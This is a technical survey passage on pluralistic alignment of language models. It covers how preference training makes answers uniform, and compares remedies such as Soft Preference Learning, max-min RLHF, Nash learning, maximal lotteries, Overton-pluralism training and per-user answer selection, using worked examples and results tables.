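| Training | Weight on entropy | Weight on cross-entropy | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, low $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Standard, high $\beta$ | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| Soft Preference Learning | 1 | 0.1 | 55% |

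Raising $\beta$ in the standard objective stops the amplification, but the majority's favourite then appears only one time in seven. Soft Preference Learning produces it at close to the population's rate of 60%.

The usual quick way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities for each next token. This can also produce nonsensical tokens, and the risk grows with the length of the answer. If the higher temperature creates a 1% chance of a nonsensical token at each step, only 37% of 100-token answers will avoid one. Soft Preference Learning also flattens probabilities, but across whole answers, so a coherent answer stays more likely than a garbled one.

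Slocum and colleagues show the difference with a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. A model trained with DPO wrote about a Dr. Amelia and her father in both samples. At a temperature of 1.4, the same model changed the relative but drifted into fragments of computer code. The model trained with Soft Preference Learning changed both the doctor's name and the relative, and its stories stayed readable.

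In a broader test, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on HH-RLHF and generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairings of three variety measures with three quality measures. On six of them, it also beat every other sampling method tested. On hard school mathematics problems, a model trained with Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match DPO's results with 128, though DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

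Quality still fell when $\alpha$ was large, and the best results came from settings well short of proportional representation. The experiment measured variety with embeddings and a language model, so it doesn't show whether people with minority tastes could find an answer they liked.

### How alike current models' answers are

The theory predicts that a trained model will repeat itself. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models do so on ordinary requests. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with GPT-4, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and chose 100 to test. Each of 25 models answered each test query 50 times. The researchers converted every answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 is identical.

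In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to describe an iPhone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, using a language model to label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in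 13.6%. Other answers compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier and many other things. When the researchers labelled some of the original study's answers, from 43 open models, the river's share was 90.2% and the weaver's 3.3%. They conclude that the answers have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and that the two-group description is wrong. Majority amplification would produce a similar pattern. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

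Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of the similarity scores matters more. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired answers to different queries, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. Two answers to the same query share a subject and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. They found a typical similarity of about 0.7, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Pairs from Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, and many people might also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore leave open whether the effect is real.

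Part of the similarity that they would discount is a shared house style. This style is a nuisance in a study of ideas, but it may be the main complaint of users who want a different style of answer. Neither study measured it separately.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements of the answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Their scores are therefore a poor guide for training on prompts where tastes differ.

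### Several views inside one answer

A finished model's answers may be alike for reasons other than alignment training, so Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared a model before and after that training. They gave the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (before) and Llama 2 Chat (after) 434 short controversial questions and 50 open requests for information or advice. Similarity here is the share of all distinct word stems in two answers that appear in both.

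| Questions | Model | Average similarity | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Before training | 0.17 | 37 |
| Controversial | After training | 0.36 | 412 |
| Open requests | Before training | 0.11 | 149 |
| Open requests | After training | 0.34 | 552 |

Training made the answers two to three times as similar by this measure, and much longer. Llama 2 Chat went through both supervised training on example answers and RLHF, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from RLHF. Lake and colleagues cite earlier work that found RLHF reduces variety more than supervised training does.

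But they argue that little of value was lost. When an untrained answer contained something that the trained answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the untrained answer as unhelpful. Some of the lost variety was junk, such as a block of raw data in reply to a question. On controversial questions, the untrained model usually answered yes or no, and could switch between samples, while the trained model usually presented both sides in each sample. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model had moved from distributional towards Overton pluralism, because useful material once spread over several answers now appeared in one.

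Something similar happens in newer models. In the replication by Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 answers about time offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of those answers came from five of the 15 models.

For a user who wants to know the main positions on a disputed question, this is a fair exchange, and perhaps an improvement. As with the sleep question, it does little for someone who wanted a different style, because one answer can't be both short and long, or blunt and gentle. Lake and colleagues measured information and stance but left out rewriting tasks, where style matters most. Their conclusion that alignment loses little useful content may well be right for the questions they studied, but it doesn't extend to tone or length.

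They also found that carefully chosen examples in the prompt could make the untrained model answer much as the trained one does. Training had mostly changed how readily the model gave certain kinds of answer, and had added little. This gives some hope that prompting could recover variety in the trained model, but the experiment tested the opposite, making the varied model answer like the uniform one.

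### Candidates too alike to reveal a preference

Uniform answers also make it harder for developers to learn what people want, because annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose one grieving user wants a reply that affirms their faith, while another wants a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, developers can't learn the first user's preference from their choices, however many comparisons they make.

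*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this problem is. The researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or productivity advice, and chose among four short answers. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B. On most prompts, the other three varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

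Within every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 language models and had a GPT-4o judge place the answers on the same dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter, in a region that contained only 41% of the people's scores.

The 41% figure needs two qualifications. First, the main analysis drops every case in which a person chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, so the answer said to neglect most people was the most popular option. The researchers excluded it because including it would give one side of the scale two of the four options, and they report that substantial variation remains when it is included. Second, each person's score rests on few choices. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, each participant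 saw about seven per dimension, and the average American had fewer than three per dimension left after the exclusions. Some of the spread between people must therefore be due to chance, whereas each model's score is averaged over all the prompts.

The evidence about candidate sets doesn't depend on either point. Developers usually produce candidates by sampling the same model several times independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one that leaned traditional, and 30% included at least one that leaned towards survival values. If every prompt were alike, the 15% would mean that each answer had a 4% chance of leaning traditional. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect on these rates.

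Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this with a single instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one pass, so it predicts each answer from text that includes the earlier ones and can avoid repeating them. The instruction didn't name any particular values, but coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%.

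To test whether this helps learning, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and built three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always chose the answer closest to a given value. The researchers then trained models on those choices and used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised training and DPO, where 50% means no change.

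| Value to be learned | One model, sampled independently | 21 models, sampled independently | One model, four answers in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across all the fine-tuning methods, win rates with the one-pass candidates ranged from 55% to 96%. Putting ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt instead of training the model worked less reliably, and in one case moved the model slightly away from the target. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so this tests whether the candidates contain a learnable difference and doesn't show that real users would like the trained models.

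The group also used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of all comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can tell whether people are indifferent or divided on a given prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. The dataset links each person's choices, which lets researchers test how well those choices predict new ones.

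### Ways to get more varied answers

Changing how a model samples its tokens is the easiest remedy, but the evidence that it works is weak. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens below a probability threshold that depends on the model's confidence, allowing a higher temperature. It reduced near-duplicates, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They argue that developers should also preserve variety during training, so that users don't have to configure anything. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the result is evidence only against min-p, which may not increase variety at all, and that changing the prompt reliably increases variety.

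Soft Preference Learning changes the training objective, while Diverse Preference Optimization, which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes which pairs of answers the model learns from. The latter method samples several answers to each prompt, then uses an unusual good answer as the chosen example and a common poor answer as the rejected one. Training then pushes the model towards good answers that it rarely gives. Such answers must appear among the samples, so the method should be better at preserving variety than at restoring a style the model has almost stopped producing. It also depends on the reward used to separate good answers from poor ones. If a pooled reward scores every detailed answer low, none of them will qualify as a chosen example.

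Another option is to use several models, for instance by routing each prompt to the models whose answers cover the widest range. This can help only to the extent that the models differ. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, candidate answers from 21 models made traditional and survival values somewhat easier to learn than candidates from one model, but one model writing four answers together did far better than all 21 sampled separately.

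Asking for several answers in one pass is therefore the best-supported way to get varied candidates. It needs no retraining, but the model has to write several answers for every prompt, and a person or program has to choose among them. The answers also vary only in what the instruction mentions. Zhang and colleagues asked for diverse values, and the answers in their survey were all two or three sentences long, so their results don't show how much people differ over length or how well the technique varies it. For the sleep question, a developer would have to ask for one brief answer and one detailed one.

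## One answer for users the model knows nothing about

Someone who opens a new chat, has chosen no settings and types only "How can I sleep better?" gives the model no sign of which answer they would like. All such users get answers from the same policy, so the developer has to decide in advance how much each type's preferences count. In the running example, a policy consists of three probabilities: $a$ for the brief answer, $b$ for the detailed one and $c$ for the compromise. A type 1 user has an expected utility of $a+0.7c$ and a type 2 user $b+0.7c$. No choice of probabilities gives both types the maximum utility of 1, and developers can divide the shortfall between them in several ways.

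### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min training looks for the policy that does best by whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed it after proving what they call an impossibility result for training on a single pooled reward. They compare the pooled policy with the one that training would produce from a group's own reward. The alignment gap is how much a group loses by getting the pooled policy, measured by its own reward minus the usual penalty. For group $u$,

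$$\text{gap}(u)\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^{2}L D^{2}}\;\varepsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u).$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\varepsilon_u$ measures how unusual its preferences are, and $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ are constants of the reward model and the policy. For a given pair of answers, the distance between two groups is the difference between the fractions of each group that prefer the first answer. $\varepsilon_u$ is $u$'s distance from some reference group minus the largest distance of any other group from that reference group. The theorem applies only when $\varepsilon_u$ is positive. With two groups, $\varepsilon_u$ is the distance between them. In the running example, the last factor is 0.4 for type 1 users and 0.6 for type 2 users, so the guaranteed loss is larger for the minority.

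"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem compares the pooled policy with one made for a single group, and when groups want different answers, any shared policy falls short of that standard for at least one group. Max-min training can divide the shortfall differently but can't remove it, because it also produces a shared policy.

The method needs a reward for each group, and developers rarely know what the groups are. Chakraborty and colleagues infer them with a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard technique for finding hidden clusters. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their recorded choices. For example, if one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6,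 multiplying each set gives 0.50 and 0.12, so the annotator goes in the first group. Each reward model then trains on its members' comparisons, and the two steps repeat until the groups stop changing. The data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but need not identify them.

The language model then trains on

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

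At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current model, then makes an ordinary reinforcement learning update to increase the lowest average. When another group becomes the worst off, the updates switch to that group.

In the running example, max-min picks C, which gives everyone 0.7. Always choosing A would give type 2 users 0, and alternating evenly between A and B would give each type 0.5. The averaged reward also picks C, but if C were worth 0.55 to both types, the averaged reward would pick A, at 0.6, while max-min would still pick C. Group sizes don't affect max-min's choice. If 99% of users were type 1, it would still pick C, for an average of 0.7, even though A would average 0.99.

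So max-min gives majorities, sometimes large ones, answers they like less for the sake of a few people. It would protect a group that the clustering step created out of noise as much as a real one. The rule is also open to Shirali and colleagues' objection that an unknown constant in a group's reward can decide which group looks worst off.

### What the max-min experiments tested

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews for two simulated groups. The larger group, with 80% of the users, preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences are easy to satisfy together, so the experiment shows that max-min training can suit both groups where pooled training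 didn't. It doesn't test a direct conflict, such as one group wanting short reviews and the other wanting long ones.

A larger experiment on Tulu 2 7B used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from three pairs of groups with differing preferences, with 60 users in the training data for each pair. By the fourth round, the clustering step had put every user in the right group. A pooled reward model became less accurate for the smaller group as the imbalance in the data grew. On the first pair, its accuracy for group B fell from 70% with equal numbers to 42%, worse than guessing, when group A had ten times as many users. The next table shows how often GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers better than the original model's, first for group A and then for group B.

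| Pair | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Max-min did best in every comparison here, but the test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. Its lead over pooling with equal groups could be mostly chance. Its lead over the 10-to-1 models is larger for group B, but Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users in the data from which max-min learned its groups, so that comparison changes both the data and the method. People would most want max-min to work for a small group with little data, but *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that max-min training does significantly worse when the data are imbalanced. The paper proposes using traits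 that the groups share to improve the reward estimates.

### A contest between policies

Nash learning, which has the best possible worst-case guarantee in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, does away with scores for single answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. One policy's win rate against another is the average of this probability over the answers they produce:

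$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

Now imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy and each receives its win rate against the other. Nash learning looks for

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The two players are in the same position, so the solution wins at least half the time against any rival. If both players choose it, neither can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

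The Nash solution's advantage over a pooled reward is clearest when majority preferences form a cycle, which can happen even if every user's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equally common types of user rank three formats for the same content. The first type ranks them table, paragraph, list; the second list, table, paragraph; and the third paragraph, list, table. Two thirds of users prefer a paragraph to a list, two thirds prefer a list to a table, and two thirds prefer a table to a paragraph. If the model always used the same format, two thirds of users would prefer one particular alternative. The Nash solution uses each format a third of the time and ties with every other policy.

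A pooled reward has to rank the formats, and tiny differences in the share of each user type decide the order. If the first type makes up 32% of users and the others 34% each, the total win rates are 1.02 for the list, 1.00 for the paragraph and 0.98 for the table. With no penalty, training would give the list every time. The Nash solution gives the paragraph 36% of the time and the other two 32% each. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a small change in the population should cause only a small change in the policy. A preference model also depends less on which pairs of answers the annotators saw than a pooled reward does, at least with ample data, because it learns each pair's win rate directly.

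In training, the current model writes one answer and an opponent writes another. Munos and colleagues favour an opponent that blends the current model with the starting model. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the current model's answer beats the opponent's, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that, for an idealised version of the algorithm, the latest model itself approaches the equilibrium, so developers don't need to keep earlier ones.

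"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested the method on summarising text. The best version beat a standard RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2, a Google language model, while a version trained purely against itself won 48.9%. The paper says the experiment isn't meant to show that Nash learning is superior, since the two methods rely on different learned models and a fair comparison would need more work. Comparisons by a single automated judge also can't measure how well either method serves people whose preferences conflict.

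The running example has no cycle. A beats each of the other answers 60–40, so without a penalty the Nash solution gives A every time. Type 1 users get a utility of 1, type 2 users get 0, and the mean is 0.6. Like Borda count, the rule ignores how much people care, and a 51% majority would be enough to determine every answer. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, the equilibrium gives A 58% of the time, C 25% and B 17%. This raises type 2 users' expected utility to 0.34.

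### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had this idea in the 1960s, when Germain Kreweras proposed what they now call a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the options that no other set beats on average in head-to-head majority votes. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Nash solution for a single prompt is a maximal lottery if there is no penalty. If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, and it spreads its probability only when no such option exists. Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change how often the lottery picks that answer, counting all copies together. This is useful when a model generates many versions of the same reply, though near-copies can still change the result.

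Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested the difference by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. In an invented population, 40% ranked red first, then green, then blue, and 60% ranked blue first, then red, then green. RLHF made the model answer red almost every time, while a method that approximates maximal lotteries made it answer blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue, though nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. With cyclic preferences, the RLHF model gave one arbitrary colour, and the model trained with the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time.

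Maura-Rivero and colleagues count red as a failure because most people prefer blue. But red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is last for 40% of people. If a first choice is worth 1, a second 0.7 and a last 0, red has a mean utility of 0.82 and blue only 0.6. Pooling has a real defect, since its result changes when green is removed, but correcting it this way could leave people worse off on average. The method is also some way from routine use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that max-min training, Nash learning and maximal lotteries make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of the connections are not yet settled practice.

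### Matching the population

If 60% of users like A best and 40% like B best, distributional pluralism applied to users' favourites has the model give A 60% of the time and B 40%. It never produces C, because C is nobody's favourite. Type 1 users average 0.6 and type 2 users 0.4, so the mean over all users is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$. Both types would be better off with C every time.

| Rule (no penalty) | Answers given | Type 1 | Type 2 | Mean |
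|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Averaged reward | C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Nash learning | A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Population proportions | A 60%, B 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

The person asking gets the other group's favourite 48% of the time, so matching a population's distribution doesn't by itself serve its members.

Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship. It draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. Its great merit is that nobody gains by lying about their favourite, because a report counts only if the person who made it is drawn. Under Borda count, by contrast, type 2 users could gain by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of an alignment rule that gives people no reason to lie. Sampling also looks better when a person uses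 the model repeatedly. Halpern and colleagues note that drawing from a mixture of policies keeps variety over time, which can be valuable in creative work. For instance, someone who asks for ten slogans may want ten different kinds.

### Covering several views in one answer

Overton pluralism puts several views into the same answer instead of choosing one. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train models that do this without being instructed to. Their data come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with machine-written perspectives that people reviewed. They removed duplicates and added perspectives where there were too few, so that each situation had at least five distinct ones.

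The model first lists its perspectives and then writes a summary for the user. A smaller model measures how similar each listed perspective is to each reference perspective. Two perspectives match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity passes a threshold. Both are then removed from the pool, so the model can't earn credit twice by rewording one point. Coverage is the share of reference perspectives with a match, and uniqueness is the share of listed perspectives that remain after near-duplicates are merged. If a model lists six perspectives, two of them near-duplicates, and matches three of the five references, its coverage is 60% and its uniqueness is 83%. The reward is up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for correct formatting. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

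Without the small uniqueness reward, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers kept getting longer as training went on. Adding the reward made their length level off and slightly improved coverage. However, giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage reduced coverage substantially.

The researchers measured success with a separate model that estimates, from 0 to 100, how well an answer expresses each reference perspective. They also used OP-Bench, an outside benchmark of social and political questions where a perfect score is 1.

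| Model | Score on held-out ValuePrism situations | Score on OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after the new training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The training clearly improved Qwen3-8B, including on questions unlike those in its training data. Its lead over GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, is less impressive because it appears only on situations that resemble the training data. A model can score higher on those by learning how the references tend to divide up and word an issue. A model also gets no credit for a view missing from the references, however many people hold it, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the references may lean towards the values of majority groups.

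All of this concerns opinions, several of which can fit in one answer. An answer can't be both brief and detailed, but a long answer that opened with a short one might suit type 1 users better than B alone, since they could stop reading early. The training also teaches the model to list perspectives in a fixed template and then summarize them. Even a complete list would disappoint someone who wanted a plain recommendation.

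### When people have to share an answer

Some answers have to be the same for everyone, such as a clinic's public leaflet on sleep, or the rules or venue a group asks an assistant to draft or choose. The developer or the group then has to choose a rule for combining preferences. A leaflet on a disputed question can set out several positions, but a binding decision has to settle on one. Max-min suits a decision that could seriously harm a minority. A majority rule such as Nash learning has the advantage that most members would vote for its result over any alternative, if such a result exists. A lottery is harder to defend for a one-time decision because the losing side gets no later draw.

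Groups can also change the options before choosing among them. Halpern and colleagues point to systems, such as the Habermas machine, that write consensus statements or mediate a group's deliberation. In the running example, such a system would try to write a better C.

The sleep question is different when users ask it in private, because giving one person a short answer doesn't stop another from getting a long one. In the running example, no shared policy can achieve a mean above 0.7, but giving each user their favourite answer would be worth 1 to everyone.

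## Choosing among candidate answers for each user

A developer who gives everyone the same answer has to choose it before knowing who is asking. For a given prompt, the best average utility such a developer can achieve is

$$V_{\text{shared}}=\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_u\big[r_u(y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users and $r_u(y)$ is short for $r_u(x,y)$. A system that knows who is asking can choose afterwards, and achieves

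$$V_{\text{per-user}}=\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_{y}\,r_u(y)\big].$$

The formulas differ only in whether the maximum comes outside or inside the average. In the running example, $V_{\text{shared}}$ is 0.7 and $V_{\text{per-user}}$ is 1.

### Why choosing per user is never worse

Take any answer $y^{*}$. For every user, $r_u(y^{*})\le\max_y r_u(y)$, because $y^{*}$ is one of the answers that the maximum ranges over. Averaging both sides over users gives

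$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[r_u(y^{*})\big]\le\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_y r_u(y)\big].$$

This holds for every $y^{*}$, including the best shared answer, so $V_{\text{shared}}\le V_{\text{per-user}}$. Randomising doesn't help the shared policy, since the average utility of a mixture can't exceed that of the best answer in it.

Let $y^{*}$ be the best shared answer. The gain from personalisation is the average over users of $\max_y r_u(y)-r_u(y^{*})$. This difference is never negative, so the average is zero only if the difference is zero for practically every user. Personalisation therefore adds nothing exactly when one answer is the favourite, or tied for favourite, of practically every user, even if users disagree about all the other answers.

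When there is a gap, its size depends on how good the compromise answer is. If C were worth 0.95 to both types, both would still rank the answers in the same order, but knowing which type a user is would add only 0.05. Decision theorists call this gap the expected value of perfect information.

Comparing utilities between people matters less here than it did for a shared answer. If the choice for each user is perfect, everyone gets their favourite answer, so nobody does worse than with any shared answer. Whether a utility of 0.7 means the same to both types of user affects only the size of the average gain.

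### The case of two candidates

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between two answers as a game. A player who has to pick an answer before learning which user will judge it does best by always picking the majority's favourite. With a 51–49 split, this leaves 49% of users unhappy. If the player learns the user's identity first, they can pick that user's favourite.

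Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, prove the same inequality for AI agents that plan and use tools on a user's behalf. Their example is a one-day trip to Tokyo, for which one user wants museums and another wants anime. Let $z_u$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers the first of two plans. Always choosing the same plan satisfies users with probability $\max(\mathbb{E}_u[z_u],\,1-\mathbb{E}_u[z_u])$, and choosing for each user satisfies them with probability $\mathbb{E}_u[\max(z_u,1-z_u)]$. Since $\max(z,1-z)=\tfrac12+|z-\tfrac12|$, the gain from choosing per user is

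$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\,|z_u-\tfrac12|\,\big]-\big|\,\mathbb{E}_u[z_u]-\tfrac12\,\big|.$$

Two populations can both split 60–40 between the short sleep advice and the long plan but benefit differently from personalisation. If every user is nearly indifferent, with $z_u=0.6$, the gain from personalisation is $0.1-0.1=0$. If 60% always want the short answer and 40% always want the long one, the gain is $0.5-0.1=0.4$. Pooled comparisons are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to determine whether personalisation would help.

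Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the gain is typically positive when preferences vary, and that it increases with disagreement. Their formula supports a narrower claim, that the gain is positive only when some users have $z_u$ above one half and others have it below. If half the users have $z_u=0.55$ and the rest have $z_u=0.95$, their preferences differ a good deal, but they all lean towards the same plan, so giving everyone that plan works as well as choosing for each user.

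### When the system is unsure who is asking

Now suppose the system has to guess each user's type, and is right with probability $q$ for both types. It gives A to users it classifies as type 1 and B to everyone else. A user gets 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average is $q$. The compromise answer, C, gives every user 0.7 without any guessing, so personalising this way is worse than giving everyone C when accuracy is below 70%. Compared with C, a user gains 0.3 from a right guess and loses 0.7 from a wrong one.

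A system with 65% accuracy would still beat the pooled reward, which picks A in the noiseless version of the example and averages 0.6. An experiment that compares personalisation only with a pooled reward can therefore show an improvement even when a better shared answer would have helped users more.

The system can do better by treating its guess as uncertain. Let $p$ be the system's probability that the user is type 1. The expected utility is $p$ for A, $1-p$ for B, and 0.7 for C. The best choice is A when $p$ is above 0.7, B when it is below 0.3, and C in between.

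Suppose a system identifies users' types with 65% accuracy and is given that 60% of the population is type 1. Out of 100 users, it labels 53 as type 1, and 39 of those labels (74%) are right, which is enough to justify giving all 53 users A. It labels the other 47 as type 2, but only 26 of those labels (55%) are right, so these users should get C. Total utility is $39+47\times0.7=71.9$, an average of 0.72 per user. The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies.

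| Accuracy of the guess | Always A or B | A, B or C, depending on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 60% accuracy, no guess moves $p$ past either threshold, so everyone gets C. At 80%, every guess does, and the compromise drops out.

These gains depend on calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 74% happen about 74% of the time. A system that was right 65% of the time but always 90% confident would never choose C, and would average 0.65. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on real users' choices from PRISM. Predicted probabilities were off by 8.4 percentage points on average for a pooled reward, and by 2.7 for the paper's per-user reward, which accounts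 for uncertainty about each user.

The thresholds also depend on how much people value the compromise, which comparisons alone don't show. If C were worth 0.5 to both types, the break-even accuracy would fall from 70% to 50% and C would never be the better choice. The strength of a user's preferences can be ignored only when their ranking is known for certain.

### Best-of-N with a per-user reward

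Best-of-N can choose an answer for each user if the system scores the candidates with $r_u(x,y)$ instead of a pooled reward. All users share one language model, and only the scoring differs.

The proof above applies to any candidate set. If $r_u$ is right, picking a candidate for each user is at least as good as picking one for everybody from the same set, though it is no better if the candidates are all alike.

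Most methods score candidates with a learned reward model. *PrefReward* (2026) instead derives a preference distribution from each text and scores a candidate higher the closer its distribution is to the user's average. Averaging one user's preferences can cause the same problem as pooling preferences across users, because the average for someone who likes terse emails and thorough reports fits neither.

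Users could also choose for themselves, which requires no $r_u$. If the system shows A and B side by side, each user can take their favourite. In the running example, this beats the compromise as long as the penalty for having to read both is less than 0.3. That is plausible for two versions of sleep advice, but much less so for eight long reports. Each choice also gives the system a comparison to learn from.

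Another option is to condition the model before it writes, for instance by telling it to answer in one sentence. This takes a single generation and can bring out a style that the model rarely produces by default. It works best when someone can put the preference into words. Barreto and colleagues showed two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten choices by a simulated user and asked them to predict the user's other choices. Both did no better than chance, while a reward model designed to adapt to individuals was right about 70% of the time with the same number of examples. The simulated users had odd tastes, such as a liking for adverbs, so the models might do better with ordinary ones. A system can also combine conditioning with selection by generating several answers from a personalised prompt and then scoring them.

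### How many candidates a minority style needs

Per-user selection can return only what the model has generated. If each independent sample has the style a user wants with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $N$ samples has it is $1-(1-s)^N$. Reaching a 90% chance therefore takes

$$N\ge\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-s)}.$$

Training against a pooled reward makes minority styles rare in the model's output. In the earlier 60–40 example with $\beta=0.1$, the trained model gave the detailed answer in 1.7% of samples.

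| Share of samples with the style | Candidates needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 4% | 57 |
| 1.7% (1.705% before rounding) | 134 |

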